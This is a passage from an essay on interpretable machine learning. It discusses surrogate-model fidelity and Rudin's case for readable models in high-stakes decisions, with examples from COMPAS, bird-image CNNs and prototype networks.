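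*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement in predictions) from internal fidelity (agreement in how the two models reach them). The usual test of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and measures how well the rankings match. This is difficult for a CNN because attribution methods often disagree about the network's ranking. Zhang and colleagues built trees on the network's filters, which allowed a more direct test. Near the root, the trees classified birds nearly as well as the network did, but their match with its filter contributions was only 0.21.

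One check, which *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* also proposes, is whether refitted surrogates keep using the same features. This can reveal that the choice between the face and the tail was arbitrary, but it can't detect a surrogate that picks the wrong feature every time. A developer can also deliberately build a model that makes surrogate explanations misleading, so an auditor should not rely on fidelity alone when the developer has something to hide.

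### Should high-stakes decisions rely on surrogates at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these problems cannot be fixed and that people should use readable models instead. The main steps are:

1. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Every other explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
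3. A user who cannot know whether a given explanation is right cannot trust it, or the model it explains.
4. Readable models can usually be about as accurate as black boxes.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

The first step is true of what a model computes but not of how it is written down. "Positive if the face or the tail is visible" gives the same class as the three-region network for every masked image, and it is much easier to read. Rudin would answer that the network then counts as interpretable and that one should use the rule instead. That is a good answer, although the network may still have been needed to find the rule. Craven and Shavlik's trees, which learned from a network, were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data alone. Rudin accepts black boxes as a tool during development.

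The second step follows for surrogates, but many explanations do not try to replace the model. A gradient is exact for small enough changes, and removing a watermark from an image correctly measures the watermark's effect on that image. Such explanations are incomplete but not wrong. Rudin separately objects that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. Her example is a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, separate classes better than that, but her objection is consistent with Colin and colleagues' finding that heat maps did not help people predict a network's answers on ImageNet.

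Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time and concludes that a tenth of its explanations are wrong. This is less serious if only outputs matter, because a doctor can run both models on a scan and discard the explanation if they disagree. The more serious objection is that the surrogate can agree with the model on that scan and still rely on different features.

The example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so the linear model could have used race to approximate scores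 that do not depend on it directly. COMPAS may still depend on race, but the surrogate cannot show whether it does. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would prevent much of the confusion.

How much an error matters also depends on the use. A surrogate that is wrong for 3% of images can still suggest a shortcut worth testing on the network, but it is a poor basis for telling a defendant why a court denied bail. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), which studies language models, argues that inexact explanations can be useful. It proves that the loss from using an explanation to guide predictions shrinks to zero as the explanation approaches the true one. That result supports using inexact explanations to improve predictions, but not to explain a bail decision to a defendant.

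Strong evidence supports the fourth step for tables with meaningful columns. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data, and interpreting the results led to larger improvements by exposing errors in the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues, however, hold that complex models are typically more accurate, and give this as the reason for explaining them afterwards.

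Images are the hardest case for this step, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage there. Rudin proposes a network with a prototype layer, which compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, but they are much less readable than a list of three rules because convolutional layers still compute the similarities. Someone who sees two matching heads cannot tell whether the network matched their shape, their colour or the sky behind them.

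Rudin also gives a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which Vidal and Ferry and others call the Rashomon effect. If the set of accurate models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This hypothesis is unproven, and even if it is true, finding the simple model can be computationally hard.

The Rashomon effect also limits what anyone can learn from a readable model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models, and another training run could produce one that works differently. A three-rule list shows exactly how it makes a decision, but it doesn't show that a good decision had to depend on those features.

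The same paper's policy proposals are more cautious than its argument. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Neither depends on a readable model always being good enough, and the second would produce the evidence needed to check whether one is. If no readable model came close to a CNN's accuracy on a set of medical images, the first rule would allow the CNN, but its users would still have to test any explanation of it.
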